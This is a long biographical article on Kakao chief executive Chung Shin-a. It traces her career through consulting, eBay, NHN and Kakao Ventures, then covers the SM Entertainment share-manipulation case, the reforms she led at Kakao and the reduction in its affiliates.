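# Chung Shin-a: career from venture investor to chief executive of Kakao

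## Education and early career, to 2013

Chung Shin-a, born in 1975, is the chief executive of Kakao, the South Korean internet company that runs the messaging app KakaoTalk. She took the post on 28 March 2024 (Kakao, 2024), and two years later shareholders approved a second term that runs to 2028 (Kakao, 2026). Before becoming chief executive, she spent ten years at Kakao's venture capital firm, which backs young start-ups. She had earlier worked in management consulting, online retail and web search. Kakao plans to split in two on 1 January 2027 if shareholders agree at a meeting on 17 December 2026, and Chung is to head KakaoAI, the new company that will hold KakaoTalk and the AI business.

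Her Korean name, 정신아, has no settled spelling in Latin letters. Kakao's English pages use Shina Chung, with the family name last. Korean newspapers that publish in English use Chung Shin-a, Chung Shina and Jeong Shin-ah, among others. Asia Business Daily's *[Profile] Jeongsin A Appointed as New CEO of Kakao* has one spelling in its headline and another, Jeong Sin-ah, in its text, and the same newspaper's *Kakao CEO Jung Shinah Featured in Forbes* has a third.

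### Kakao, its affiliates and the CA Council

Kakao and Naver, which owns the search portal of the same name, are South Korea's two internet giants. Fortune's *Kakao* put monthly users of the KakaoTalk app at 47 million, more than 90% of the population, and Fortune's later *Shina Chung* gives 49 million. Kakao has built or bought businesses around the app in payments, taxi-hailing, web comics, digital banking and music streaming.

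The founder, Kim Beom-su (Brian on the company's English pages), had earlier helped establish NHN, the company behind Naver. His next venture, iWeLab, went more than three years without a successful product and used up the money he had put into it before launching KakaoTalk in March 2010. According to the company history in Kakao (2022), KakaoTalk had close to 10 million users a year later and more than 40 million by late March 2012. The history also traces Kim's interest in financing other founders to the years before KakaoTalk, when a very young Korean company could expect little help from venture capitalists.

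At a press conference in March 2011 for Podotree, a small app company whose service later became Kakao Page, part of the group's entertainment arm, Kim said he wanted to "help 100 CEOs grow" by joining them at the incubation stage, taking equity stakes and advising on management. The phrase came to stand for the way Kakao itself expanded. Kim gave the manager of each business unit the autonomy to build it up like a start-up, according to *From “100 CEOs” to “Two Engines”* (Lee, 2026). This approach added companies as well as products, and the Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition regulator, counted 147 domestic affiliates (companies belonging to the group) at the peak in May 2023. Sales and mergers had reduced the number to 92 by August 2026.

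So many affiliates took up much of the parent company's attention. According to Kakao figures reported by Lee, 85% of the board's major decisions over the five years to August 2026 concerned subsidiaries, as did 84% of internal investment reviews in the last of those years. Kakao published the figures to argue for the split, so they are not neutral, but they give an idea of how much of a Kakao chief executive's job lies outside KakaoTalk.

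The CA (Corporate Alignment) Council, which some of Kakao's English press releases call the CA Consultative Body, coordinates the group. It devises corporate strategy and oversees the subsidiaries, according to Daum's *Crisis-hit Kakao appoints first-ever female CEO to ease troubles*, and the Korean press calls it the group's "control tower". The chief executives of its member companies vote on who leads it. On 28 September 2026, they confirmed Kim Do-young as co-chair alongside Chung, who had chaired the council until then (김, 2026, *인적분할 앞둔 카카오 CA협의체 김도영-정신아 공동 의장 체제로*). Kim is to run KakaoX, the company that will keep the affiliates and investments. The council will dissolve once the split is complete, because the two companies will then manage themselves independently.

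Chung holds two jobs. As chief executive, she runs Kakao itself, which is centred on KakaoTalk. The bank, the taxi-hailing firm and the other affiliates have their own chief executives, and she coordinates their plans chiefly as head of the council.

### Yonsei and Michigan

Chung studied French language and literature along with business administration at Yonsei University, a private university in Seoul. She also has a master's degree in marketing from Yonsei's graduate school of business and an MBA from the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

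Sources describe the Yonsei master's slightly differently. Asia Business Daily lists a master's in marketing, Daum calls it an MBA, and the curriculum vitae in Kakao's *Board* gives a "Marketing Master of Business Administration". The February 2024 version of KoreaWho's *Chung Shin-a* lists two master's degrees in business administration, one from each university. The names for the Yonsei degree look like different translations of the same qualification, a business master's in marketing.

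None of these profiles dates Chung's Michigan degree. Each lists her education before her jobs, as a curriculum vitae normally does, so the order doesn't show when she went to the United States. A Korean born in early 1975 would ordinarily have entered university in 1993 or 1994 and, after four years for a bachelor's degree and two for a master's, finished in 1999 or 2000. Chung's first job began in 2000, which hardly leaves time beforehand for a full-time American MBA, usually a two-year course, unless she did the Yonsei master's later. This timing suggests that she took the MBA between 2000, when she joined her first employer, and 2007, when she joined her second, as young consultants often do. If so, she worked as a consultant for much less than the seven years between those dates.

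In January 2026, Chung told the Kakao group's new recruits to "continue humanities learning to deepen your thinking" but to be ready to switch quickly from one technical subject to another. She said that being at home with AI depended more on asking good questions and judging the answers well than on the tools. She also drew on her own experience when discussing careers, but Kakao's account of the event does not include what she said about it (Kakao, 2026). Her advice about the humanities may reflect her own mixed education, which included French literature, though she did not make that connection in the published remarks.

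### Consulting, e-commerce and search

Chung began her career in 2000 as a consultant at Boston Consulting Group, an American strategy consultancy. Asia Business Daily and Daum both give that year, and KoreaWho's 2024 profile lists her title as "strategy consultant". The profiles don't mention her clients, the industries she covered or the office she worked from. Consulting firms seldom disclose whom they advise.

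In 2007 she moved to the Asia-Pacific headquarters of eBay, the American online marketplace. Asia Business Daily gives her title as strategy manager. Kakao gives it as "Manager of Strategy and Business Development", which suggests a broader role, because business development usually covers partnerships, acquisitions and entry into new markets, while strategy alone might mean only analysis and planning. South Korea was an important country for eBay at the time. The company had owned Auction, one of the main Korean shopping sites, since 2001, and in 2009 it bought control of Auction's rival Gmarket. There is no record of how much of Chung's work concerned Korea or whether she had any part in the Gmarket deal, though a regional post in strategy and business development would have been close to a deal of that size.

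She joined NHN in 2010 and stayed for about three years. Some profiles name this employer as Naver and others as NHN. Both are right, because NHN owned the Naver search portal until a corporate split in 2013, when the portal business took the name Naver. Asia Business Daily and KoreaWho's 2024 profile give her rank as "senior manager", while Kakao gives it as "General Manager", which to an English reader suggests someone in charge of a whole business. The most likely explanation is again translation, since *bujang*, the Korean corporate rank for the head of a department, is translated both ways. "Senior manager" is the safer reading until a Korean document confirms her rank. What her department did is also unknown.

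While Chung worked at NHN, Koreans took to smartphones and KakaoTalk went from its launch to tens of millions of users. Kim Beom-su, who had left NHN to start his own company, said in a 2012 newspaper interview that vested interests had formed around search boxes on the web, but that a small service built on a small idea could become a platform on phones. NHN owned the most important search box in the country, so Chung was working for the established company while Kakao, which she would later lead, was finding its market. There is no sign that she knew Kim from NHN or that her work there concerned mobile services, and a strong claim about what she learned from watching the change would need her own testimony.

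Of the dates for these moves, two sources support 2000, but only Asia Business Daily supports 2007 and 2010. Kakao's board page gives no dates for her earlier jobs, and the later version of KoreaWho's *Chung Shin-a*, from February 2025, gives only their order.

The same weakness leaves a gap at the end of the period. Three years from 2010 would end between the end of 2012 and the end of 2013, and Chung joined K-Cube Ventures, which later became Kakao Ventures, in 2014. She may have moved almost directly from one job to the other or had more than a year in between. Kakao (2023), the statement in which the company named her as its next chief executive, lists nothing between Naver and the venture firm. The profiles do not account for 2013, which she may have spent at NHN, on a break or in other work.

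In that statement Kakao credited her with deep expertise in "IT-commerce" and a grasp of its commerce and advertising businesses. Her early jobs make this plausible, since eBay is an online marketplace and a search portal like Naver earns much of its money from advertising. But Kakao named nothing that she built, bought or turned around at any of the three companies, and it attributed her skill in analysis to her decade in venture capital. Her titles suggest that she spent much of the period before 2014 helping other people decide what their companies should do, and no profile lists a company that she ran herself in those years.

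## Ten years at Kakao Ventures, 2014 to 2023

K-Cube Ventures was two years old when Chung joined it in 2014. Kim Beom-su had started the firm in March 2012 with his own money, while Kakao was still making losses, and he chaired its first board. Its first chief executive was Rim Ji-hoon, who came from the venture capital arm of Japan's SoftBank. Rim lists himself as K-Cube's founder in his CV. Like Chung, he had also worked at Boston Consulting Group and Naver.

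Accounts of K-Cube's starting capital differ by a factor of ten. Kakao's English company history gives 50 billion won, while *Daum Kakao, K Cube Ventures Chairman Kim, Bum-soo 100% Equity Acquisition* (Lee, 2015) gives $4.5 million, or about 5 billion won. The smaller sum is far more likely, because K-Cube's first fund was only about $10 million. The larger figure may be a translation error, since large sums in Korean are expressed in units of 100 million won and a translator can easily add a zero.

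### Investing before there was a product

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and tries to sell them at a profit years later. In 2012 Korean venture capitalists mostly invested in IT-service companies and high-tech manufacturers that had already grown. K-Cube looked for internet, mobile and games companies in their first or second year, and sometimes backed founders who had not yet registered a company. Its partners had no sales figures to study, so they judged the people and the idea. Kakao describes their rule as "find one good reason to succeed and fill in the remaining gaps". Early on, they made a new investment almost every week.

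The rule suits the way seed investments pay off. An investor can lose no more than the sum invested but can gain many times that. Someone who puts equal sums into 50 companies and loses everything on 49 still doubles the money if the last returns a hundred times its stake. In *내가 '스타트업 투자'를 바라보는 멘탈 모델*, an essay on start-up investing, the Kakao Ventures director briandwjang argues that finding the team that might grow a hundredfold matters much more than screening out the teams that will fail.

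Kakao Ventures backed the start-up Dunamu in 2013, but Dunamu's early services drew little response. Kim Ki-jun, a partner at the firm, told Kakao that he had waited because the reasoning behind the business was solid and the founder had a reputation as one of the best engineers. Dunamu went on to run Upbit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and became a unicorn, a private company worth more than $1 billion.

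Korea Credit Data is an example of how the firm filled in the gaps. Its founder, Kim Dong-ho, had started a survey company, Open Survey, at 24, and had enough experience and probably enough money to begin again without help. He took seed investment from Kakao Ventures in 2016, before he had a product, because he saw it as the start of a working partnership. His app for small shopkeepers, Cash Note, came out in May 2017. It gave owners one screen with the figures they need every day, such as card fees, delivery orders and the share of sales from regular customers. Kakao doesn't say what the one good reason for investing was. It could well have been Kim's record or the market, since by his account other companies were selling financial data services to large firms and consumers but not to shopkeepers.

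Cash Note first ran inside KakaoTalk, which most shopkeepers already had on their phones. Kakao Ventures also helped Kim with back-office work, the press, difficult decisions and introductions to later investors. Kakao, a credit card company, a bank and some telecom companies became shareholders, which gave possible competitors a reason to cooperate. Cash Note signed up 10,000 shops in under four months and its millionth shop in April 2022. Kakao Ventures invested again after the company's value grew more than a hundredfold. Kakao picked this case for an anniversary article, so it shows the method at its best. The partner interviewed in the article said the hardest outcome was a company that makes just enough money to survive and never grows.

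Founders in the firm's portfolio, which it calls its "family", also helped one another. From August 2012 until the pandemic, they met almost every month to compare problems, such as a co-founder who had lost interest. Some later did business together. For example, the games company Neptune bought Ool Blue, another company in the portfolio.

### From partner to head of the firm

Chung joined the firm as an executive director and partner, according to Asia Business Daily. A partner in a venture firm normally finds start-ups, argues for them among colleagues and advises the founders after investing. The role differed from her earlier strategy jobs because a partner invests based on her own judgment of people.

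In March 2015 Daum Kakao, as Kakao called itself after merging with the web portal Daum, bought all of Kim Beom-su's shares in K-Cube and put in another $13.5 million. K-Cube, which had backed more than 40 start-ups by then, kept its own management and its freedom to choose investments. The purchase brought Chung into the Kakao group about a year after she joined K-Cube.

That August, Daum Kakao chose Rim, then 35, as its sole chief executive. *Daum Kakao to boost mobile business* (Yoon, 2015) reported that the company wanted fresh momentum as growth in mobile games slowed. Rim writes that Kakao hired him in a crisis, when revenue, operating income and the share price were all falling. He ran the company until 2018. Chung was therefore the second chief executive Kakao took from its venture firm at a difficult time.

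After Rim's departure, Yoo Seung-woon was running K-Cube by February 2017. FNTIMES's *k cube ventures managing director* (2017) reported that Shin Min-kyun, a former executive of the games company NCSoft, would join him as co-head. The firm took the name Kakao Ventures in March 2018. Chung became chief executive that year and Kim Ki-jun vice president, according to Venture Square's *Kakao Ventures “Invests 33.7 billion Won into 43 start-ups* (2018).

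Chung may have shared the post at first, but this is unconfirmed. Venture Square, Kakao and Asia Business Daily all report that she became head in 2018, and none mentions a co-head. Yoo and Shin had run the firm together the year before, so she could have overlapped briefly with one of them. A later writer could also have confused their joint leadership with her tenure.

Venture Square says Chung had been at the firm for "5-6 years or more" by December 2018, which would mean she joined in 2012 or 2013 and would close the gap in her record after Naver. But 2014 is the safer date, because Kakao and Asia Business Daily both give it, and someone who started that year would have been in her fifth calendar year by December 2018.

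Few women run Korean venture capital firms. Asia Business Daily's *25 Meetings a Week, Met Over 1000 Founders*, published after Chung had moved to Kakao, counted seven female chief executives among the 224 members of the industry association and named her as a prominent woman in the field. An investor named Um told the newspaper that the industry was closed and depended on ties between senior and junior men. Chung also served on the organising committee of COMEUP, a start-up festival in Seoul. COMEUP's *Startup Valley* (2022) lists her as a former committee member, alongside the heads of the online grocer Kurly and the property app Zigbang.

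### Running the firm, 2018 to 2023

In 2017, the year before Chung took over, the firm had more than 120 companies in its portfolio and 110 billion won under management. Kakao expected the totals to pass 240 companies and 360 billion won by the end of 2022, which would double the portfolio and more than triple the money in about five years. The firm's five funds already totaled 204.6 billion won in December 2018, according to Venture Square. Funds usually take months to raise, so Chung's predecessors may have started raising some of that money.

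In 2018 the firm invested 33.7 billion won in 43 start-ups, including follow-on investments in companies it had already backed. It moved into augmented reality with LetinAR and Spatial and into blockchain with Codebox and Tera, and it backed teams that were expanding into India. Lunit, which makes AI software for detecting cancer, was among the companies that had received three or more investments from the firm.

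The clearest change in Chung's years was in the help the firm gave founders. According to briandwjang, the firm restated its mission in 2018 and then tried various programmes to carry out the second half of its rule, which was to fill in the rest. That year it set up a "value-up" team to advise portfolio companies, beginning with games and blockchain, and brought in the head of Neptune for the games side. In 2023 it tried an entrepreneur-in-residence scheme, in which an entrepreneur works inside the venture firm and helps portfolio companies diagnose and solve their problems. It also began an annual survey of founders' opinions of the firm.

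These programmes began under Chung, but nobody has recorded which were her idea. The director credits the firm's way of thinking to its leaders and members together. Founders seemed to like the results. In 2024, the year she left, Kakao Ventures was founders' most preferred venture firm in surveys by Startup Alliance and Outstanding.

The firm's most famous result also dates from her time in charge. In December 2021 it wound up its first fund, which had returned about 100 times its money. Kakao says no Korean venture fund had done this before. Rim says the fund turned $10 million into more than $1 billion, with an annual return of about 70%. A hundredfold gain over the fund's nine and a half years would be about 62% a year, but the higher rate is plausible if investors paid in some of the money later or got some back sooner.

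Chung deserves little of the credit for choosing that fund's investments. Rim raised it in June 2012, two years before she arrived, and the firm had backed Dunamu by 2013. As head of the firm she would have had more say in when to sell. The fund closed at a good time, just before higher interest rates and the war in Ukraine brought on what Kakao calls a "venture ice age". But venture funds normally have a fixed life, so the closing date may have been set by the fund's terms rather than her reading of the market.

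During the downturn in 2023, Chung's last year at the firm, Kakao Ventures invested in 12 start-ups, its lowest number ever, according to Ko (2024) in *Bet on innovations with societal impact*. Kim Ki-jun said the main cause was a fall in the number of new start-ups. Chung had also taken on work at Kakao itself by then, including a board seat from March 2023, but Kim did not mention this as a cause.

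### Which investments were hers

Chung's own deals are hard to identify. When Kakao named her as its next chief executive, it credited her with driving investments in AI and robotics, mobile platforms, games and digital healthcare, and with taking start-ups from their beginnings to unicorn status, but it named no companies. Korean-language interviews from those years, with her or with founders, are the most likely place to find a deal attributed to her.

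Kim Ki-jun was responsible for several of the firm's best-known investments. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Ventures Appoints Kim Kijun as New CEO* credits him with 50, including Lunit, Korea Credit Data, the chip designer Rebellions and SelectStar, which prepares data for training AI. Ko reports that Kim backed Lunit when others disagreed. Kakao Ventures was Lunit's only seed investor and joined its next six funding rounds. Lunit is now a listed company. Kim found Rebellions before it was incorporated, and within three years it was worth 800 billion won.

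The start-up SelectStar received 400 million won from Kakao Ventures in July 2019, while Chung was in charge. Its founder told *Startup Interview*, a series from the Korean science university KAIST, that he had heard Kim, Chung's vice president, had made the decision. Kim had mentored the team at a KAIST start-up competition and liked how well it carried out the tasks he set. So Chung's vice president could find a company, get to know its founders and decide on the investment, and her part as head of the firm may have been small.

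Kim's 50 investments are only about a fifth of the 240 companies in the portfolio, so Chung could have led many of the others. The director's essay lists several well-known investments the firm made while she was a partner, without saying who led them: Dable in 2015, the local marketplace Danggeun and the calendar app TimeTree in 2016, and the home-services company Saenghwal Yeonguso in 2017. Chung may have led any of these, but the dates alone are not enough to credit her. *창업자가 카카오벤처스를 선택해야 할 이유*, another post by the same director, briandwjang, presents teamwork as a reason for founders to choose the firm, so some deals may have had no single lead.

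Chung has a stronger claim to credit for the firm's later support of these companies. In August 2021 Danggeun raised 178.9 billion won at a valuation of 3 trillion won, and Kim Cheol-hyun's article *Danggeun Market Raises 178.9 Billion KRW Investment* lists Kakao Ventures among the existing investors that took part. Chung had been running the firm for three years by then, so she was responsible for how it divided its money between new investments and companies it already backed, whether or not she first found Danggeun.

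In her published remarks from the period, Chung said little about how she picked founders or markets. At the end of 2018 she told Venture Square that the firm wanted to be a "reliable partner of start-ups" and to help early teams become lasting successes, which almost any seed investor would say. The detailed views on record about AI are Kim's. By Ko's account, Kim turned to machine learning in 2014, when most investors were chasing apps, and K-Cube was concentrating on AI by early 2017, before Chung became its head. She led a firm with a strong record in AI, but the available evidence suggests that much of the credit belongs to Kim.

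### Kim Ki-jun takes over

Kakao Ventures named Kim Kijun as Chung's successor on 18 December 2023, five days after Kakao announced her move. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Kijun Officially Appointed as New CEO of Kakao Ventures* dates his formal appointment to 27 March 2024, the day before she took over at Kakao. Kim had studied nuclear engineering and founded a company, Ideaworks, in 2004. He joined Kakao Ventures when it opened in 2012, two years before Chung.

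Kim kept much of what the firm had been doing. He made the entrepreneur-in-residence scheme permanent and kept the focus on very young companies, but planned to look for more of them in the United States and other countries. He was less keen on ordinary internet services. He told Ko that being first to turn a web service into a mobile one was no longer a good strategy, and he saw more promise in combining AI with robotics.

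## Kakao's crisis and her appointment, 2023 to March 2024

Chung joined Kakao's board in March 2023, the same month the company won control of SM Entertainment, a K-pop pioneer. Kakao's conduct in the takeover contest led to a criminal case against its founder that lasted until November 2026. By December 2023, when Kakao chose her as its next chief executive, investigators had arrested its investment chief, one of its executives was publicly accusing it of malpractice, and a former chief executive was suing over his bonus.

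### The contest for SM Entertainment

A management dispute broke out at SM in February 2023. Its former chief producer, Lee Soo-man, agreed to sell most of his shares to HYBE, a rival K-pop company. HYBE then made a tender offer, publicly offering to buy shares from any holder at a fixed price of 120,000 won each for a limited time. Such an offer works only while the market price is lower, because shareholders who can get more on the stock exchange have no reason to accept.

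SM's share price rose above 120,000 won. On 28 February, the last day of the offer, HYBE asked South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Service, to investigate. It complained that someone had bought 2.9% of SM's shares through a single branch of a securities firm, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Bok-hyun "Confident in Uncovering the Truth"*.

Kakao and its affiliate Kakao Entertainment followed with their own tender offer in March, at 150,000 won a share, and HYBE withdrew its bid while that offer was open. According to 정's (2026) timeline, *카카오 SM엔터 인수부터 김범수 무죄 확정까지 '격랑의 3년 9개월'*, the two companies bought 8.33 million shares, which would have cost about 1.25 trillion won. They ended up with 39.87% of SM, more than any other shareholder.

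The criminal case concerned shares Kakao had bought on the exchange in February, while HYBE's offer was still open. Investigators alleged that Kakao and a private equity firm, One Asia Partners, had spent about 240 billion won over four days to keep the price above 120,000 won and so defeat the offer. They pointed to bids above the market price and orders timed for the end of the trading day. Prosecutors later said that Kakao bought 1.05 million shares on 28 February alone for 130 billion won, or about 124,000 won each.

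The regulator's investigators searched Yulchon, a law firm that had advised Kakao, in August 2023. In October they arrested Bae Jae-hyun, Kakao's chief investment officer. They questioned Kim Beom-su, Kakao's founder, for 16 hours, from 23 October into the next morning. On 26 October they sent the case against Bae and two other investment executives to prosecutors and recommended charges.

### What prosecutors had to prove

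Buying a large block of shares is likely to push the price up, which is legal. But Article 176 of South Korea's Capital Markets Act makes it a crime to move the price deliberately. Korean lawyers call this a "purpose crime", meaning prosecutors must prove a specific purpose as well as intent.

Two lawyers interviewed for The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Referred to Prosecution* disagreed on how hard it would be to prove an illegal purpose. Yesang Gyun, a former prosecutor, said that wanting to stop another company from acquiring SM was not one of the purposes the law defines. Park Seong-ha thought that prosecutors could prove the purpose indirectly, from a pattern of high bids or of orders near the market close. According to Legal 500, a guide to law firms, many cases of unfair trading had gone unpunished or been lightly punished because the burden of proof was strict, and parliament responded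 in 2023 by adding administrative fines.

The executives also faced a charge under the "5% rule", which requires investors acting together to report within five days a combined holding of more than 5%. This charge depended on whether Kakao and One Asia Partners had agreed to buy SM shares jointly.

In the SM case, the defendants faced five years to life in prison if convicted of manipulation that made more than 5 billion won in illegal profit. A court could also fine Kakao for its executives' crimes unless the company had supervised them with due care. A fine would have endangered Kakao's 27.17% stake in KakaoBank, the group's internet bank, which had no part in the takeover. A non-financial company may own more than 10% of an internet bank only if it has not been fined for certain offences in the previous five years, and regulators can order a company that breaks this condition to sell shares.

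### Two acquittals

Prosecutors indicted Kim Beom-su on 8 August 2024, about two weeks after his detention and more than four months after Chung became chief executive. They later asked for 15 years in prison and a fine of 500 million won. The Seoul Southern District Court acquitted him on 21 October 2025, along with Kakao, Kakao Entertainment, Bae and the other executives on trial.

The judges accepted that the purchases had affected SM's share price but did not accept that this made them manipulation. Financial News' *Background to Kim Beom-soo's Acquittal?* (2025) sets out their reasons. The size, timing and spacing of Kakao's orders differed from the usual pattern of manipulative trading. The market expected SM's share price to keep rising after HYBE's offer ended, so it was believable that Kakao simply wanted the shares. The court also doubted that Kakao had needed to control SM. Prosecutors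 said Kim had told his team to take control "peacefully", but nobody at the meeting remembered it. The judges thought that if he did say it, he probably meant that Kakao should negotiate with HYBE.

Much of the case relied on testimony from Lee Jun-ho, a former head of investment strategy at Kakao Entertainment, who said that Kakao and One Asia Partners had conspired to manipulate the price. The judges did not believe him. He had changed his account to fit the charges while under pressure from a separate investigation and repeated requests for his arrest, according to 최 (2026), in *'SM 시세조종' 김범수 무죄 확정…공소청 '상고 포기'[상보]*. He then applied for leniency on the grounds that he had reported himself, and prosecutors did not charge him. The court, unusually, criticised the investigators, warning that such pressure "can distort the truth and lead to unjust outcomes".

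Prosecutors appealed a week later. The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Appeals First-Instance Acquittal of Kakao's Kim Beomsoo* reports their argument that the court had neglected messages and recorded calls in which the people involved discussed manipulating the price. Prosecutors said that in other calls these people planned how to answer investigators, and someone gave instructions to memorise the answers. Kakao's lawyers replied that the trial court had already examined this evidence and that prosecutors had edited parts of it misleadingly.

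Prosecutors also argued on appeal that the trial court had misread the law by requiring proof that the orders themselves were abnormal, in addition to proof of a series of trades of the kind the act describes. If that argument had succeeded, a bidder that bought heavily during a rival's tender offer would have had more reason to fear prosecution, even if its orders looked ordinary.

The Seoul High Court upheld the acquittals on 20 November 2026. It held that a company fighting for control of another may buy shares on the market by normal means, and that punishing all buying that moves a price "could lead to an unlimited expansion of the scope of criminal liability". It also found no proof of a conspiracy. Lee (2026), in *Founder's acquittal expected to accelerate Kakao's restructuring*, lists Bae and Hong Eun-taek, Chung's predecessor as chief executive, among those the court cleared. Chung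 told employees she hoped the verdict would help rebuild public trust.

Prosecutors had until 27 November to take the case to the Supreme Court. The Korea Times' *Kakao founder's acquittal finalized as prosecutors decide not to appeal* (2026) reported that day that they had decided not to, making the acquittals final. Prosecutors said they had considered both judgments and the chance of success on appeal.

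The result also removed the threat to the KakaoBank stake, but Kakao had spent more than three years under suspicion. After the first acquittal, the company said the investigation and trial had kept it from responding quickly to market changes. That explanation is convenient for a company that had fallen behind, though The Asia Business Daily's *Free from the Shadow of Stock Price Manipulation* similarly contrasted Kakao's internal restructuring with Naver's faster investment in AI. When Chung accepted the job in December 2023, she could not know how long the case would last or whether Kakao's founder would go to prison.

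### The other complaints against Kakao

Critics were attacking Kakao's expansion before the SM case. At the end of June 2023, when the group was near its peak size, it had ten publicly listed subsidiaries, according to KED Global's *Kakao taps venture capital unit head as new CEO to lead reform* (2023). KED Global called the expansion "extremely aggressive" and reported criticism that Kakao's corporate governance was poor for a company of its standing.

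Some of the complaints had turned into official inquiries. The Fair Trade Commission was investigating how Kakao Mobility, the taxi-hailing affiliate, charged commission. Kakao Entertainment was under investigation for allegedly overpaying for a drama production studio. These inquiries concerned affiliates, but the public blamed Kakao as a whole.

Shortly before Chung's nomination, Kakao also faced accusations from inside. Kim Jeong-ho, a manager at the CA Council, made what KoreaTechDesk called "revelations", and Daum carried a report that an unnamed executive had accused the company of malpractice over property projects and golf memberships. These were one insider's claims, and the reports of Chung's nomination cite no finding that confirmed them. They still did damage because they came from within the body that was supposed to bring order to the group.

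The dispute closest to Chung was a lawsuit over a performance bonus, brought by Rim Ji-hoon, the founding head of K-Cube Ventures and later Kakao's chief executive. KoreaTechDesk listed it among Kakao's troubles on the day of her nomination and, in the headline of a related article, named Kakao Ventures as the defendant. Chung was running Kakao Ventures, the renamed K-Cube, at the time.

### Kim Beom-su's plan and Chung's rise

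Kim Beom-su responded by leading the reform himself, becoming chairman of the new Management Innovation Committee (some English reports call it the Management Reform Committee) in late 2023. On 11 December he told employees that Kakao needed fundamental change and would give up the "autonomous" style of management he had introduced. Park reported in *Kakao nominates female CEO* that he was even ready to change the company's name.

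Chung took on three more roles in the group during 2023 while continuing to run Kakao Ventures. She became a non-executive director of Kakao in March and took charge of the business division at the CA Council in September. By December she was also a standing member of Kim's committee. She had by then had nine months to study Kakao's services as a director and about three to deal with its affiliates through the council.

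On 13 December 2023, two days after Kim's speech, the board's nominating committee put forward Chung, then 48, as the only candidate for chief executive. Kakao said it needed a leader who could carry through major change, and cited her knowledge of IT and her understanding of the problems growing companies face. Her two main tasks were to strengthen Kakao's AI technology and to build systems that met society's expectations. She was also to lead a task force that would plan and implement the reforms. In a message to staff quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Beom-su's Bold Move to Replace Leadership*, Kim said he judged that she could strengthen the company internally and also find new growth in AI.

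Chung called the job a heavy responsibility and said Kakao had little time to change. Translations of her statement differ on its most important point. In Kakao's English version she promised "responsible management attuned to societal needs", while in KED Global's she promised responsible management "rather than autonomous management only for growth". KED Global's version is probably closer to what she meant, because it agrees with Kim's speech and with what she said in January. That promise also amounted to a public break with the way Kakao had grown since its early years.

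Chung's own career had benefited from the freedom Kakao gave its affiliates, which Kakao Ventures also had while she rose to lead it. After advising founders who made their own decisions, she would now have to limit what the heads of affiliates could decide.

### Doubts about an insider

Hong Eun-taek remained chief executive until Chung took over in March. Prosecutors were investigating both him and Kim over SM, which would have made it hard for him to present himself as leading a clean start, though the courts later cleared him. Kim thanked him for leading Kakao in difficult circumstances and for thinking about the changes it needed.

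The disputed trading ended on 28 February 2023, before Chung joined Kakao's board, and prosecutors never charged her. She knew the group well but had not run any of the affiliates under investigation. In ten years of working with start-ups, she had seen many companies struggle with growth, much as Kakao was.

Still, she was an insider. KED Global described her as one of Kim's most trusted executives and said she had been a strong candidate in earlier reshuffles. Reform meant undoing arrangements Kim had made, and he chose her while leading the reform himself. An outsider might have found it easier to challenge him, but one without his support might have had little authority over affiliate heads used to running their own companies. Her closeness to Kim could therefore have helped her as much as it compromised her.

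Kakao's labour union welcomed the prospect of new leadership but said that replacing chief executives should be the "first step of corporate reform, not the last" (*Kakao names new chief in push for radical reform*, 2023). This was reasonable, since a new chief executive would change little if the affiliates carried on as before.

The press mostly wrote about the size of the job. *Kakao names first female CEO as part of reform to overcome challenges* listed internal conflict, the investigations and a public image that had "plummeted". It also reported that Kakao was expected to stop adding subsidiaries and giving their executives wide powers. She would soon face a test, because the terms of 77 affiliate chief executives were due to end in March or April 2024. Her experience was another open question for investors, because she had never led a listed company or a consumer service used by most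 of the country.

### From nominee to chief executive

On 18 December, five days after her nomination, Chung took reporters' questions after an executives' meeting at Kakao's building in Seongnam, south of Seoul. Park (2024) wrote in *Kakao to beef up reform drive in 2024* that the company was preparing measures to reverse public hostility.

The first large change came on 2 January 2024, when Kim Beom-su and the chief executives of 13 affiliates met to relaunch the CA Council. Kim and Chung became its co-chairs, with committees for management reform and strategy under them (Kakao, 2024). Chung headed the strategy committee. She said the group would leave behind the "loose autonomous management approach of the past" and strengthen its central leadership (*Kakao restructures Corporate Alignment Council*, 2024).

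A month later, on 2 February, Chung held her first official meeting with the Compliance and Trust Committee, an independent body chaired by Kim So-yeong that monitors legal compliance and ethics at Kakao's affiliates. The heads of Kakao Mobility and Kakao Pay, the payment affiliate, also took part. The committee said it would work with them on reform, and it announced a website and protection for whistleblowers, according to Kakao (2024). Kakao clearly needed a safer way to report wrongdoing after an executive had taken his complaints to the public.

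On 13 February, the council used its new authority to require a risk review by each of its committees before an affiliate could make a new investment, raise money, sell shares or change its governance. The affiliate would then report to the Compliance and Trust Committee before making a final decision (Kakao, 2024). Affiliates had multiplied and sold stakes in themselves through such decisions, which their heads could no longer make without outside scrutiny. Reviewing deals before investing was familiar work for a venture investor like Chung. But she shared the chair with Kim, and Kakao presented the rule as the council's decision, so it is unclear how much of it was her idea.

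Shareholders elected Chung to the board on 28 March 2024 at the annual meeting at Kakao's headquarters on Jeju Island, and the board made her chief executive the same day. Shareholders also elected two other internal directors and two external ones. Kakao announced plans for an AI unit and for a corporate structure with clearer lines of responsibility. Chung was the first woman to lead the company. Choi Soo-yeon had run Naver since March 2022, so women now led South Korea's two largest internet companies.

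## Chief executive, March 2024 to December 2026

Kim Beom-su was detained over the SM Entertainment share purchases in late July 2024, less than four months after Chung became chief executive. This left her as the only co-chair of the CA Council able to deal with the affiliates day to day, while she also ran Kakao. She was leading the council alone by September 2026, when it gave her a new co-chair. The restructuring after mid-2024 was therefore more clearly her work than the reforms she and Kim had announced together, though he remained Kakao's largest shareholder.

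### Fewer affiliates and higher profits

Kakao had 142 affiliates when Chung joined the council in 2023 and 132 when she became chief executive, according to The Korea Times (2025). In an October 2025 letter to shareholders, she put the number at 99 and said it would fall to about 80 by the end of the year. It ended the year at 94, which was 38 fewer than when she became chief executive 21 months earlier but well above her target.

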